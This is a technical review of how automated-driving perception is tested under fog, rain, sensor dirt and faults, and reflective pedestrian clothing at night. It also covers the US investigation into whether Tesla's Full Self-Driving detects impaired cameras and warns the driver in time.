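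Other sensors further weaken the case for a human limit. In *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset with several densities of fog, adding radar to camera and lidar improved detection at every density. The simulation assumed that fog does not affect the radar, so the size of the benefit may differ in real traffic. A car with such a radar should be able to detect some vehicles that no human driver can see. But for the camera network alone, the human limit may be stricter than necessary if the radar reliably detects what the camera misses. Developers can resolve this by setting the main requirement for the combined output of all sensors and deriving the camera's requirement from it.

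The human limit also doesn't account for how soon a car must react. Suppose that fog prevents people from recognising a stopped car until they are 60 metres away. With one second to react and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 28 metres to stop from 50 km/h but 83 metres from 100 km/h. A network that exactly matches human vision would therefore recognise the stopped car in time to avoid a crash at the lower speed, but not at the higher one. Even with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the car would need almost 61 metres to stop from 100 km/h.

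The 200-millisecond glimpse makes it even harder to compare participants with drivers, who watch a scene develop over several seconds and may recognise things that participants missed. Drivers also get tired and look away, which the experiment did not measure. Comparing the stop-sign detector with a competent human driver, as Hawkins proposes, would therefore take an experiment with moving scenes and realistic distances.

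### Several conditions at once

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, measured detection against stopping distance. In the driving simulator CARLA, a car approached a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h) while five general-purpose object detectors searched its camera images for the sign.

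The first set of tests varied cloud, rain, fog and the sun's height and direction, at three levels each. The sign was either unobstructed or affected by one of three vehicles, including an ambulance that hid part of it. This gave 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. A second set of 1,056 scenarios used more severe weather and more obstacles, such as trees, graffiti and altered signs.

For each distance, the researchers calculated the mean of the five detectors' confidence scores and used the standard deviation as a measure of disagreement. Scores below 0.20 counted as zero. To pass, the mean had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance, and then stay there. The formula for the stopping distance D in metres is:

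D = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

Here, s is the speed in km/h, r is the reaction time in seconds and f is the friction between tyres and road. On a dry road with a reaction time of one second, the formula gives a little under 26 metres, and the researchers used 25.55 metres. The paper calls this a comfortable stop, but the formula assumes the tyres use nearly all the available grip.

The researchers describe four scenarios from the first set, all with the ambulance in front of the sign:

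| Weather and light | Distance at which mean confidence reached 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Clear, daytime | 13.55 m |
| 67% rain, night | About 12.5 m |
| 67% rain, 33% cloud, daytime | 11 to 12 m |
| 33% rain, 33% fog, 67% cloud, night | 11 to 12 m |

In the last scenario, the sun was 10 degrees below the horizon, the lowest setting in the study's first set. The car covers the remaining 11 to 12 metres to the sign in less than a second, so with a reaction time of one second, it would pass the sign before it started to brake.

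The ambulance, rather than the bad weather, was the main cause of this delay. It alone had already reduced the detection distance to 13.55 metres, so a test of that one factor would also have revealed the danger. Weather and darkness delayed detection by only about two more metres. The sign is obstructed in all four examples, so they do not show how the same weather would have affected detection without the ambulance.

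In rain at night with the ambulance, mean confidence rose to 0.68 at about 16.5 metres, fell to 0.55 three metres later and then rose again. In one of the more severe scenarios, with a tree in front of the sign, heavy rain, fog and a sun 10 degrees above the horizon, mean confidence passed 0.75 at about 19.5 metres but then dropped and did not recover fully until about 8 metres. A test that records only the first detection would miss these drops. If the planning software started to brake at that detection, it might release the brakes when the sign was no longer detected.

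The study used the dry-road stopping distance of 25.55 metres even in rain. On wet asphalt with a friction value of 0.25, the same formula gives about 51 metres. Rain can therefore shorten the distance at which the car detects the sign while doubling the distance it needs to stop. Some scenarios that passed at 25.55 metres might fail at 51 metres.

Tests that vary one condition at a time can miss failures that arise only when conditions combine. As a simplified example, suppose a detector needs 40 per cent of the original contrast to find a sign, and that fog, dusk and a dirty windscreen each cut contrast to 70 per cent of its previous level. Any two together leave 49 per cent, which is still enough, but all three leave only 34 per cent. A developer who tested every condition alone and in pairs would find no failure.

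The number of combinations makes this difficult to avoid. In the first set of tests, only 14 scenarios are either the starting point, with clear weather and an unobstructed sign, or differ from it by one factor. The other 958 change at least two factors. Vassilev and colleagues ran them all, but acknowledge that this becomes impractical with more factors or finer steps. They suggest random sampling or a search focused on the conditions the detectors are most sensitive to.

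Their measure of disagreement has the same weakness as an invariance test. If two detectors report the sign with a confidence of 0.9 and three miss it, the standard deviation is 0.44, which is a clear warning. If all five miss it, the standard deviation is zero. In a road test at 25 mph (40 km/h) with a person standing in front of the stop sign, all five missed it until the car was inside its stopping distance of 19 metres, and their mean confidence reached 0.75 only at about 13 metres. The five detectors were trained on the same image collection, so they may miss the same signs. The researchers point out that low disagreement together with low confidence can indicate that the whole group has failed.

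### How much rain is 33 per cent?

CARLA's rain setting is a percentage with no physical unit, so a developer cannot tell from a pass at 33 per cent how much rain the car can handle. Some image-based tests use physical units. *CD-Buffer* (2026), for example, uses added fog with a visibility of 50, 75 or 150 metres and added rain of 75, 100 or 200 millimetres per hour. This is an improvement, but someone still has to check that the artificial rain affects the sensor as real rain of that intensity would.

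Even real water from a sprinkler can differ from the setting on the control panel. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements from two European test facilities:

| Facility | Setting (mm/h) | Measured average (mm/h) |
|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 / 25 / 50 | 8.7 / 17.4 / 31.2 |
| PAVIN | 17 / 50 / 101 / 175 | 19 / 39 / 83 / 139 |

If a detector passes at CARISSMA's 50 mm/h setting and the developer uses that figure in the ODD, the car may drive in rain 60 per cent heavier than in the test.

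In another facility, Xia and colleagues measured the rain at 45 points in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long. With the system set to "drizzle", the average rain intensity along different straight paths ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 mm/h. Moving a target sideways within the same lane could therefore more than double the rain intensity between it and the sensor.

In many places the spray also contained more small, slow drops than natural rain does, although the amount of water was about right. Drop size and speed affect how rain scatters light, so the researchers compared each path with more than 10,000 samples of real rain. They also compared lidar recordings of a dummy 20 metres away with recordings made in real rain. On some paths, the lidar received more points from the dummy than it would in real rain of the same intensity, which would make a test too easy.

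From these comparisons, they calculated an equivalent real rainfall for each path. The two most suitable paths were equivalent to 11.5 ± 0.3 and 8.3 ± 0.3 mm/h. The results cover one setting and one type of lidar, and the real rain samples do not exceed 20 mm/h. A camera test would need its own comparison, because drops on the lens and changes in lighting can matter as much as the rain in the air.

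## Dirty, blocked and degraded sensors: tests by fault injection

Drops on a lens, mud, ice, scratches and a loose mounting all impair the sensor itself. Test drives would take a long time to encounter all of these, so developers also use fault injection, in which they deliberately corrupt sensor data and observe how the perception software or the whole vehicle responds. ISO gives injecting potential triggering conditions as an example of verification under ISO 21448. Under ISO 26262, fault injection is a common way to show that a safety mechanism detects the faults it should.

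*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) classifies faults in outward-facing sensors and presents an open-source toolkit that injects them into recorded data. The toolkit has 94 routines: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar.

### Five categories and two standards

| Category | Example | Standard | Routines (camera / lidar / radar) |
|---|---|---|---|
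| Hardware | A lidar's laser weakens with age | Mainly ISO 26262 | 15 / 8 / 3 |
| Environmental | Mud covers a radar | ISO 21448 | 13 / 10 / 11 |
| Calibration | Vibration shifts a camera out of alignment | Mainly ISO 26262 | 4 / 2 / 3 |
| Software | A camera stream freezes on an old image | Mainly ISO 26262 | 6 / 4 / 6 |
| Synergistic | A cracked lens lets in moisture | Both | 3 / 3 / 3 |

The root cause of a sensor's degradation determines which standard applies. Mud and a worn amplifier can weaken a radar signal by the same amount, but the mud comes from outside and falls under ISO 21448, while the worn amplifier falls under ISO 26262. Dirt on a lens is a borderline case, but it also falls under ISO 21448 because it comes from outside.

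The division between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 is less clear than it appears in the table. ISO assigns the effects of a vehicle's surroundings, including weather, to both standards. The root-cause rule also places water that enters a sensor and causes a short circuit in the environmental category, although an engineer would normally treat this as an electrical fault under ISO 26262. Possenti and colleagues call their assignment indicative and accept that a misalignment caused by ageing may fall under either standard.

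The cracked lens shows why mixed cases need their own tests. The crack is a hardware fault, and the condensation that forms behind it is environmental. Together they scatter and bend light in a pattern that changes with the moisture. If one team tests cracked lenses under ISO 26262 and another tests condensation under ISO 21448, neither will see this pattern. A monitor designed for single faults may also miss it. The toolkit's mixed cases combine entries from its other categories, so the list does not indicate how often they occur on the road.

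### Dirt on a camera, a radar and a lidar

The toolkit works on recordings from Boreas, a public driving dataset, and offers four severity levels from "mild" to "extreme". Dirt affects each type of sensor differently.

Mud or insects on a camera's protective window block the light from part of the scene. The toolkit draws semi-opaque patches on the image and keeps them in the same place for a whole burst of consecutive frames, because real mud stays where it is. A pedestrian behind a patch can disappear while the rest of the image remains sharp.

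Dirt on a radar's antenna cover weakens the signal, so a weak echo from a distant object can be lost in the noise. The toolkit simulates this by reducing the echo strength in one sector of the scan. In the "severe" example, this changed about 10 per cent of the scan's 1.34 million cells, each of which holds the echo strength for one direction and distance. That figure is on the high side because Possenti and colleagues chose the pattern with the largest effect from 100 random ones.

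The share of changed cells is also a poor measure of danger. A complete loss of data changed only about 70 per cent of the cells, because the others were already zero. A misalignment that rotated the scan but kept the echoes changed 90 per cent. False echoes from reflections changed only about 1 per cent, yet a single false echo could make the car brake unnecessarily.

Dirt on a lidar's window blocks some of the laser beams. The toolkit simulates this by deleting the points from that direction, which leaves a blind patch in the point cloud. If the software treats missing points as free road, a car in the blind patch is a serious hazard.

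For fog, the toolkit uses a physical formula for the share of a lidar return's intensity that remains at distance r:

I / I₀ = e^(−2σr), with V = 3.912 / σ

Here σ describes how strongly the fog weakens light, V is the visibility, and the factor 2 accounts for the path to the object and back. At half the visibility, 2 per cent of the original intensity remains. The toolkit deletes all points beyond V. This formula defines visibility by a contrast of 2 per cent, whereas the estimate for the stop-sign detector used 5 per cent. The same fog has a visibility of 131 metres at 2 per cent and 100 metres at 5 per cent, so a test report has to state which definition it uses.

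Most of the severity settings are not based on such a formula, and none has been calibrated against measurements of real degraded sensors. Possenti and colleagues therefore recommend treating results from the toolkit as evidence of sensitivity, not as safety figures. Their examples show how the data change but include no detection rates.

### Effects on a complete driving system

In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured how camera and lidar faults affect driving. Their method, FADE, injects these faults into Baidu Apollo, a driving system that combines both sensors. For each fault, they simulated 100 traffic scenarios and used a search algorithm to find fault settings that led to a safety violation. Violations included collisions, running a red light, obstructing other road users and failing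 to reach the destination. A violation counted only if the same car without the fault completed the scenario safely.

| Sensor | Degradation | Average violations in 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Mist on the lens | 0.2 |
| Camera | Dust on the lens | 1.8 |
| Camera | Raindrops on the lens | 10.2 |
| Camera | Mud spots on the lens | 24.9 |
| Camera | Lens covered, for example by a plastic bag | 25.8 |
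| Camera | Overexposure | 28.1 |
| Lidar | Strong light | 65.7 |
| Lidar | Rain, snow or mud on the surface | 85.8 |
| Lidar | Change in the sensor's angle | 95.0 |

The algorithm searched for harmful settings, so these figures are useful for comparing faults but not for predicting how often a dirty sensor will cause a violation on the road.

The researchers also repeated some of the violations with a real car, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. They covered part of the lens with paper, scattered confetti on it to imitate mud, and shone a powerful torch at the sensors. On average, 60 per cent of the violations recurred with a covered lens, 62 per cent with mud and 92 per cent with strong light. They repeated only cases that had failed in simulation, so these tests cannot confirm that mist and dust are harmless.

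### Injecting the effect instead of the condition

FADE has a separate model for each cause, such as raindrops or mud. Expósito Jiménez, Macher and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems*, propose modelling the effect on the sensor data instead. Fog, snow and dirt can all shorten a lidar's range, so testers delete every point beyond a chosen distance before the data reach the driving software. They also add random points to represent stray reflections, and noise to represent a dirty cover.

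In their example, a car travels towards an obstacle at up to 80 km/h:

| Lidar range | Share of runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| 80, 60 or 45 m | 0 |
| 30 m | 0.66 |
| 20 or 15 m | 1 |

A common formula for safe distances gives about 81 metres with the paper's values. It assumes that the car accelerates during its response time of half a second and then brakes at only 4.5 m/s², so a car that brakes harder does not need to see as far. When the researchers added noise instead, hazardous behaviour occurred in every run at noise densities of 0.75 per cent or more. Collisions occurred only at 5.97 per cent, so a test that counted only collisions would have missed the problem at the lower densities.

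A single fault injection test covers every condition that has the same effect on the sensor, including conditions that nobody has listed. This is the method's main advantage, because there are too many conditions to test one by one. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023), a forerunner of the method, describes the number of triggering conditions in the real world as infinite. But the injected effect has to match the real one. Real fog thins out lidar points gradually instead of removing all of them beyond a certain distance.

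To use the result, a developer also has to measure which fog, or how much dirt, reduces this lidar's range to 30 metres, and how often that happens. The 2024 example assumes that each step in the table is 2.7 times rarer than the one before. On that assumption, a range of 20 metres carries the highest risk, because 15 metres is just as dangerous but rarer, though frequencies taken from weather records could change that order.

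Unlike injecting the effect, modelling the condition itself links the results to the weather, but every model needs validation for every type of sensor. The two approaches work well together. Injecting the effect shows that this car starts to have trouble when the sensor range falls to somewhere between 45 and 30 metres. Measurements in real fog or with real dirt can then focus on the conditions that reduce the range that far.

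### Testing the warning

The same limit determines what kind of evidence a developer needs. If the lidar's range drops to 60 metres, the car should drive as it did before, and an invariance test can help to show that it does. If the range drops to 20 metres, continuing unchanged at 80 km/h would be a failure, so the developer has to test the warning from the car's degradation detection instead. The degradation detection in Tesla's Full Self-Driving is under investigation in the US.

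Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, tested whether such a warning comes early enough. A network rates the severity s of twelve kinds of degradation in a camera image, each from 0 to 1, and a formula combines the ratings into a health index:

H = (1 − s₁)^w₁ × (1 − s₂)^w₂ × … × (1 − s₁₂)^w₁₂

The weights w reflect how dangerous each degradation is. A blocked lens has a weight of 1.84, so a severity of 0.3 lowers the index to 0.52, which counts as "critical". Vignetting, a darkening towards the corners of the image, has a weight of 0.77, so the same severity lowers the index only to 0.76.

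Aher increased each degradation in steps of 0.1 and compared the level at which the index fell below 0.8 (the warning) with the level at which an object detector lost 20 per cent of its mAP (the failure). The warning came 0.5 before the failure for fog and a blocked lens, 0.3 before it for rain and low light, and 0.1 before it for motion blur. The detector's own confidence gave no warning before the failure. This is a reason to be cautious about safeguards that rely on confidence alone, such as the 98 per cent threshold in the US highway study.

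These leads are differences in severity, not in time. A lead of 0.5 might give the driver several minutes in slowly thickening fog, but no time if a splash of mud covers the lens between one frame and the next.

A long lead can also mean that the monitor is too sensitive, since a monitor that warned constantly would have the longest lead. Aher's monitor warned for all twelve degradations, although only seven of them made the detector fail. For image compression, it warned 0.9 before the failure, almost as soon as the compression began. Aher recommends choosing the threshold according to an acceptable rate of false warnings, but the experiments do not measure that rate on clean images. On real images of fog, rain and snow, the monitor recognised the weather with a balanced accuracy of 84.2 per cent, but this result is little evidence of how often it would warn falsely on a clear day.

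*Lost in Fog* (2026) tests an alarm for driving models that explain their decisions in words, and measures both missed and false alarms. The alarm goes off if the explanation changes when the researchers degrade the input, and a case counts as unsafe if the planned path shifts by more than 5 metres. With mild noise, the alarm went off in 78.7 per cent of the unsafe cases and 4.1 per cent of the safe ones. Its main weakness was that it missed unsafe cases under severe degradation, when a warning matters most. The alarm also has to compare each input with a clean version, which a car on the road does not have.

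In a car that checks ten images a second, a false-alarm rate of 4.1 per cent would mean a false alarm about every 2.4 seconds. As with false stop signs, the car could wait for several alarms in a row, but this would delay real warnings.

Even a much better monitor can produce mostly false warnings, because severe degradation is rare. Suppose a camera is blocked for one minute in every 1,000, and the monitor warns in 95 per cent of blocked minutes and 1 per cent of the others. In 1,000 minutes of driving, it would give about eleven warnings, ten of them false, and drivers would soon learn to ignore it.

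As in the stop-sign example, a 5 per cent limit on the miss rate requires 59 independent severe cases without a missed warning. A burst of 500 frames with the same patch of mud counts as one case.

An advantage of fault injection is that the toolkit labels every frame with the fault and its severity, whereas someone has to judge the severity of real dirt by eye. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) points out that different people may grade the same dirt differently, which limits how precisely a detector can be scored. But a monitor that recognises artificial mud may fail on real mud, so it also needs testing on sensors that are actually dirty.

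### When one condition impairs two sensors

A second type of sensor helps most when a condition affects only one of them. Low sun can blind a camera while a radar still measures distances correctly. But one sensor cannot always replace the other. In the Apollo tests, the lidar made up for mist and dust on the camera lens, but the camera could not make up for a dirty lidar, because Apollo relies on the lidar to locate obstacles.

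Strong light affects both of Apollo's sensors. It overexposes the camera image and occupies the lidar's detectors, which shortens the lidar's range and thins out the point cloud. Tian and colleagues found significantly more violations when the light disrupted both sensors at once.

Shared causes of blockage, even uncommon ones, can greatly increase the time that two sensors are blocked together. Suppose a camera and a radar are each blocked for 1 per cent of driving time. If the blockages are independent, both sensors are blocked for about 6 minutes in 1,000 hours of driving. If a tenth of each sensor's blocked time comes from slush that covers both, the figure rises to about 65 minutes.

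When a test models a specific condition, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues require testers to apply it to all sensors together, with the same level of detail for each. The Milan toolkit processes camera, lidar and radar data separately, so testers have to schedule matching bursts themselves. The settings are also uncalibrated, so "severe" dirt on the camera and "severe" dirt on the radar may represent very different amounts of mud.

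Some faults disrupt sensor fusion even though each sensor appears healthy. A camera that has shifted slightly still delivers sharp images, but the software may place the same vehicle in two positions. Fusion can also hide a blocked sensor. The car drives normally on the remaining sensors but has lost redundancy, and glare or spray may disable those too. A test with one blocked sensor should therefore check for a warning even if the car drives perfectly.

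## Reflective clothing at night: a physical invariance test of production cars

A clean, undamaged camera can miss a pedestrian because of the pedestrian's clothes. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, drove three production cars at night towards a dummy in four different outfits. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) found that two of the cars never slowed for the dummy when it wore reflective strips on its limbs.

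Nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the US happen in darkness. Earlier IIHS research linked pedestrian emergency braking to a 27 per cent lower rate of pedestrian crashes, but found no such benefit on unlit roads at night.

### Three cars, four outfits

The cars were a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, all small SUVs from 2023. Each approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h while an adult dummy crossed from the near or the far side. The dummy wore white clothing, plain black clothing, or black clothing with either a reflective running jacket or reflective strips 3 centimetres wide on the limbs and main joints. The crosswalk was unlit, lit at 10 lux, or lit at the 20 lux that US federal guidance recommends.

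This gave 24 conditions per car with low beams. Two more used high beams, with the dummy in black and no road lighting. Kidd and Spivey made up to three runs per condition and stopped early if a car's response was consistent. The cars hit the dummy in 59 per cent of the 167 runs. The Honda hit it in 84 per cent of its 55 runs, the Mazda in 88 per cent of its 59, and the Subaru in one of its 53.

IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) lists the average speed reduction before impact, where 100 per cent means that the car stopped in time:

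| Car | Road lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White | Black, high beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% | – |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% | – |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% | 68% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% | – |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% | – |
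| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% | – |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |

The Subaru's 82 per cent appears to describe the single run in which it hit the dummy, since it stopped in all the others.

Each figure is based on only about four runs on average, so one run without braking can lower it by 25 percentage points. That alone may explain the Honda's drop from 95 to 62 per cent for white clothing as the light increased. Kidd and Spivey did no significance tests because the sample was small. The result for the strips is more reliable because neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at any light level, whichever side the dummy came from.

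### Why the result is striking

Reflective material sends light back towards its source, so it looks bright to a driver behind the headlights. Strips are placed on the wrists, knees and ankles because people quickly recognise the way they move as someone walking, an effect called biological motion perception. Under 20 lux of lighting, the Mazda slowed by 84 per cent for a dummy in black but hit a dummy wearing these strips without slowing.

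The Subaru stopped for the dummy with strips in all but one run, which means the task was possible and at least one production system could get the necessary information from the scene.

### Clothing as an invariance test

Clothing should not decide whether a car brakes for a person. The experiment changes the clothing and keeps the road, the speed and the dummy the same, which makes it an invariance test of the whole car. If R(c) is the average speed reduction for clothing c, the rule is:

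| R(c) − R(black) | ≤ ε

With a tolerance of 20 percentage points, the Subaru passes at every light level, while the Mazda fails for the strips every time, by 30, 31 and 84 points.

Without road lighting and on low beams, the Honda passes perfectly, because it did not slow for any of the four outfits. At 10 lux it fails only for white clothing, the one outfit for which it nearly stopped. A one-sided rule describes the danger better:

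R(strips) ≥ R(black) − ε

Under this metamorphic relation, a car must not brake much less when a person is made easier to see. The Honda fails at 20 lux, and the Mazda fails at all three light levels. The Honda passes in the dark, so the test also needs to require a minimum speed reduction for every outfit.

Tests on altered images can keep everything identical except the added rain or fog. Runs on a track always differ slightly, so a physical test has to compare groups of runs. However, a physical test uses real headlights, a real lens and the car's own braking decision, so its results don't depend on how realistic artificial reflections are.

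### What failed inside the cars

A test of the whole car cannot show whether the camera, the network or the braking logic failed. Worn or broken brakes are an unlikely cause, though, because the Mazda braked hard for the dummy in black.

Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have detected the strips as separate pieces instead of a complete human form. They conclude that either the hardware is insufficient or the detection algorithms are "too brittle" for variations in pedestrians' appearance, but they say the exact cause is unclear. Another possibility is that the strips reflected so much light that they washed out the body's outline in the image.

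All three cars had at least one camera and two also had radar, so the Honda, the Mazda or both failed despite having radar. Strips of fabric should change a radar echo very little. The software may have required the camera to confirm a pedestrian before braking, a common way to limit false braking, but the experiment cannot show whether it did.

The manufacturers could find out by checking the list of objects the perception software produced in each run. If the pedestrian is on the list, the problem lies in the decision to brake. If not, the car has a perception insufficiency, and replaying the recorded images would help to show whether the camera or the network is at fault.

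According to Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can't See People* (2025), Mazda said its engineers were already using the results, with special attention to pedestrians at night. Honda promised to analyse the results of what it called "non-standard" testing. That description is accurate, but pedestrians' clothing is not standardised either. Kidd told the site that people should keep wearing reflective strips because drivers can see them.

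### A second test with road workers' clothing

The strips in the IIHS study were on black clothing, whereas road workers usually wear them on fluorescent orange or yellow. Kidd and Spivey left open whether the brighter background would help. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), from the American Automobile Association (AAA), partly answers this question with tests of four other cars. The dummy wore either its standard clothing or a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material that met the US Class 3 standard for high-visibility clothing. The cars again drove at 40 km/h, with low beams and no street lighting at night, and made five runs in each condition.

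| Car | Day, standard | Day, high-visibility | Night, standard | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

At night, the four cars together avoided hitting the dummy in 12 of 20 runs with standard clothing and 13 of 20 with high-visibility clothing. Averaged over all four cars, high-visibility clothing would seem to have helped slightly, but the Accord neither warned nor braked in any of its five runs with it.

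The Accord braked for the same clothing in every daytime run, so the triggering condition is the clothing combined with darkness. A developer who tested high-visibility clothing only by day would have missed the failure.

Five runs are too few to measure the effect for one car. With standard clothing at night, the Accord braked in three runs and did nothing in two. If clothing made no difference, chance alone would still put all three responses in the standard group about one time in 12. The Malibu's results also varied widely with the same clothing. At night it stopped once for the standard dummy and hit it four times, at speeds from 11 to 39 km/h. AAA also completed the standard runs before changing the clothing, so anything else that changed during the night could have affected the comparison. Alternating outfits between runs would remove this problem.

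AAA's definition of success affected the Tesla's result. The test driver released the accelerator after the collision warning, which slowed the car through its electric motor. In daylight with standard clothing, this alone prevented three impacts, by 14 to 22 centimetres, without the automatic brakes coming on. If success meant only avoiding an impact, these three runs would wrongly count as successes for the braking system.

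### What official tests require in the dark

IIHS has rated pedestrian braking at night for several years, using both low and high beams (*Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*). The Forester earned the top rating, "superior", and the CR-V earned the next one, "advanced". IIHS did not rate the CX-5. The test dummies, a standard adult and child, always wear black shirts and blue trousers, so the CR-V's rating did not measure its response to reflective clothing. Clothing does not fully explain the gap between that rating and the CR-V's results in the later study, though, because the car also did badly there when the dummy wore black.

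US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, issued in 2024, requires pedestrian emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. Systems must detect pedestrians "in both daylight and darkness", according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), quoted in SEMA News' *NHTSA Issues Finalized Rule on Automatic Emergency Braking*. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the pedestrian requirements apply at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). That is well above the 40 km/h at which several cars failed in the IIHS and AAA tests.

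Large manufacturers must comply with FMVSS 127 by September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving this date to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which cars from the 2025 model year did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. Despite the title, the extension is still a proposal open to public comment. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called it an unnecessary delay that endangers road users. The carmakers' association had already challenged the standard in court in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the following month, and it remained so in spring 2026, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

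The proposal would also add a procedure to check that emergency braking can detect a malfunction and alert the driver. That check would probably have missed the failures with reflective clothing, because nothing in those cars had malfunctioned. NHTSA's announcement does not mention clothing. In October 2025, AAA urged regulators to add high-visibility clothing to their tests, which suggests that the tests did not already include it.

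### How a fixed dummy hides a triggering condition

Testing organisations worldwide use dummies built to common specifications, so that results are comparable and the dummy looks like a person to different kinds of sensor. Kidd and Spivey warn that common specifications may also encourage developers to design their algorithms too narrowly. A network tuned until it detects a black shirt and blue trousers can pass the test without detecting people in other clothes. AAA's Greg Brannon likewise says in Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) that carmakers are getting better at passing the standards, but their systems are less effective outside them.

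Suppose that one in 200 pedestrians at night wears reflective strips and that a car never brakes for those pedestrians. Even ten thousand runs with the standard dummy, which has no strips, would not reveal the problem. If testers chose the dummy's clothing at random in the same proportions as on the street, they would need about 600 runs for a 95 per cent chance of using the strips at least once, but testers who thought to put strips on the dummy would need only a few runs.

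In ISO 21448 terms, reflective strips at night were an unknown hazardous scenario for any developer who had tested only with standard clothing, until the IIHS study made it known. A systematic analysis could have found it earlier. For example, the ontology method of Xing and colleagues pairs object properties with stages of sensing, and strongly reflective clothing in a headlight beam is one such pair.

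Adding one reflective outfit to the official tests would close this gap, but developers might then tune their systems to two outfits instead of one. Test organisations could avoid that by choosing outfits from a large set only after a car has gone on sale. This need not add many runs. A car that hits the standard dummy has already failed, so testers would have to try other clothing only at the speeds and light levels where the car reliably stops for that dummy.

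## Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust: the US defect investigation

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's system for steering, accelerating and braking under the driver's supervision. It relies entirely on cameras to sense the road. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, is investigating whether FSD detects when glare, fog or dust has impaired those cameras and warns the driver in time. NHTSA has not determined that FSD has a defect.

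### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), four Teslas had crashed with FSD engaged after entering areas of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another caused a reported injury.

The fatal crash involved a 2021 Model Y in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023 (Fortune, 2024). The victim, Johna Story, aged 71, had left her vehicle to help direct traffic around an earlier accident where sun glare had impaired drivers' vision, according to Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal ‘Full Self-Driving’ pedestrian crash*. The same glare may therefore have impaired both the Model Y's cameras and the driver who was meant to take over. Story's family sued, and Tesla settled on undisclosed terms.

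On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. It now covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002. The new estimate includes the 2025 and 2026 model years and counts all vehicles equipped with FSD, whether or not they have had a problem. An engineering analysis involves deeper technical testing and comparisons with other manufacturers, and is the last step before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA typically finishes one within 18 months, which would be September 2027 for this case.

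NHTSA may add more crashes to the investigation, as it is analysing six recent incidents that may be related. The subject lines of Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) and *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) show that NHTSA had also asked for data on 22 reported incidents in December 2025 and on eight in March 2026.

### A failure to detect and warn

In October 2024 NHTSA described the alleged defect as a failure "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility. The agency now describes it as a failure of FSD's degradation detection system to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

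Under the first description, the system could still count as having failed if it warned the driver in good time but the car then drove into a stopped vehicle in fog. Under the second, the cameras do not have to see through the fog, as long as the system detects that they cannot and alerts the driver early enough. The newer wording suits a Level 2 system, where the driver is the fallback.

NHTSA also limits the investigation to conditions that the vehicle cannot clear. This may exclude ordinary rain and darkness, because wipers and headlights can deal with them.

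NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports interim findings that, in the crashes under review, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, with missing or late warnings. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Object detection and the function meant to recognise its limits therefore failed together, leaving the driver poorly prepared to respond.

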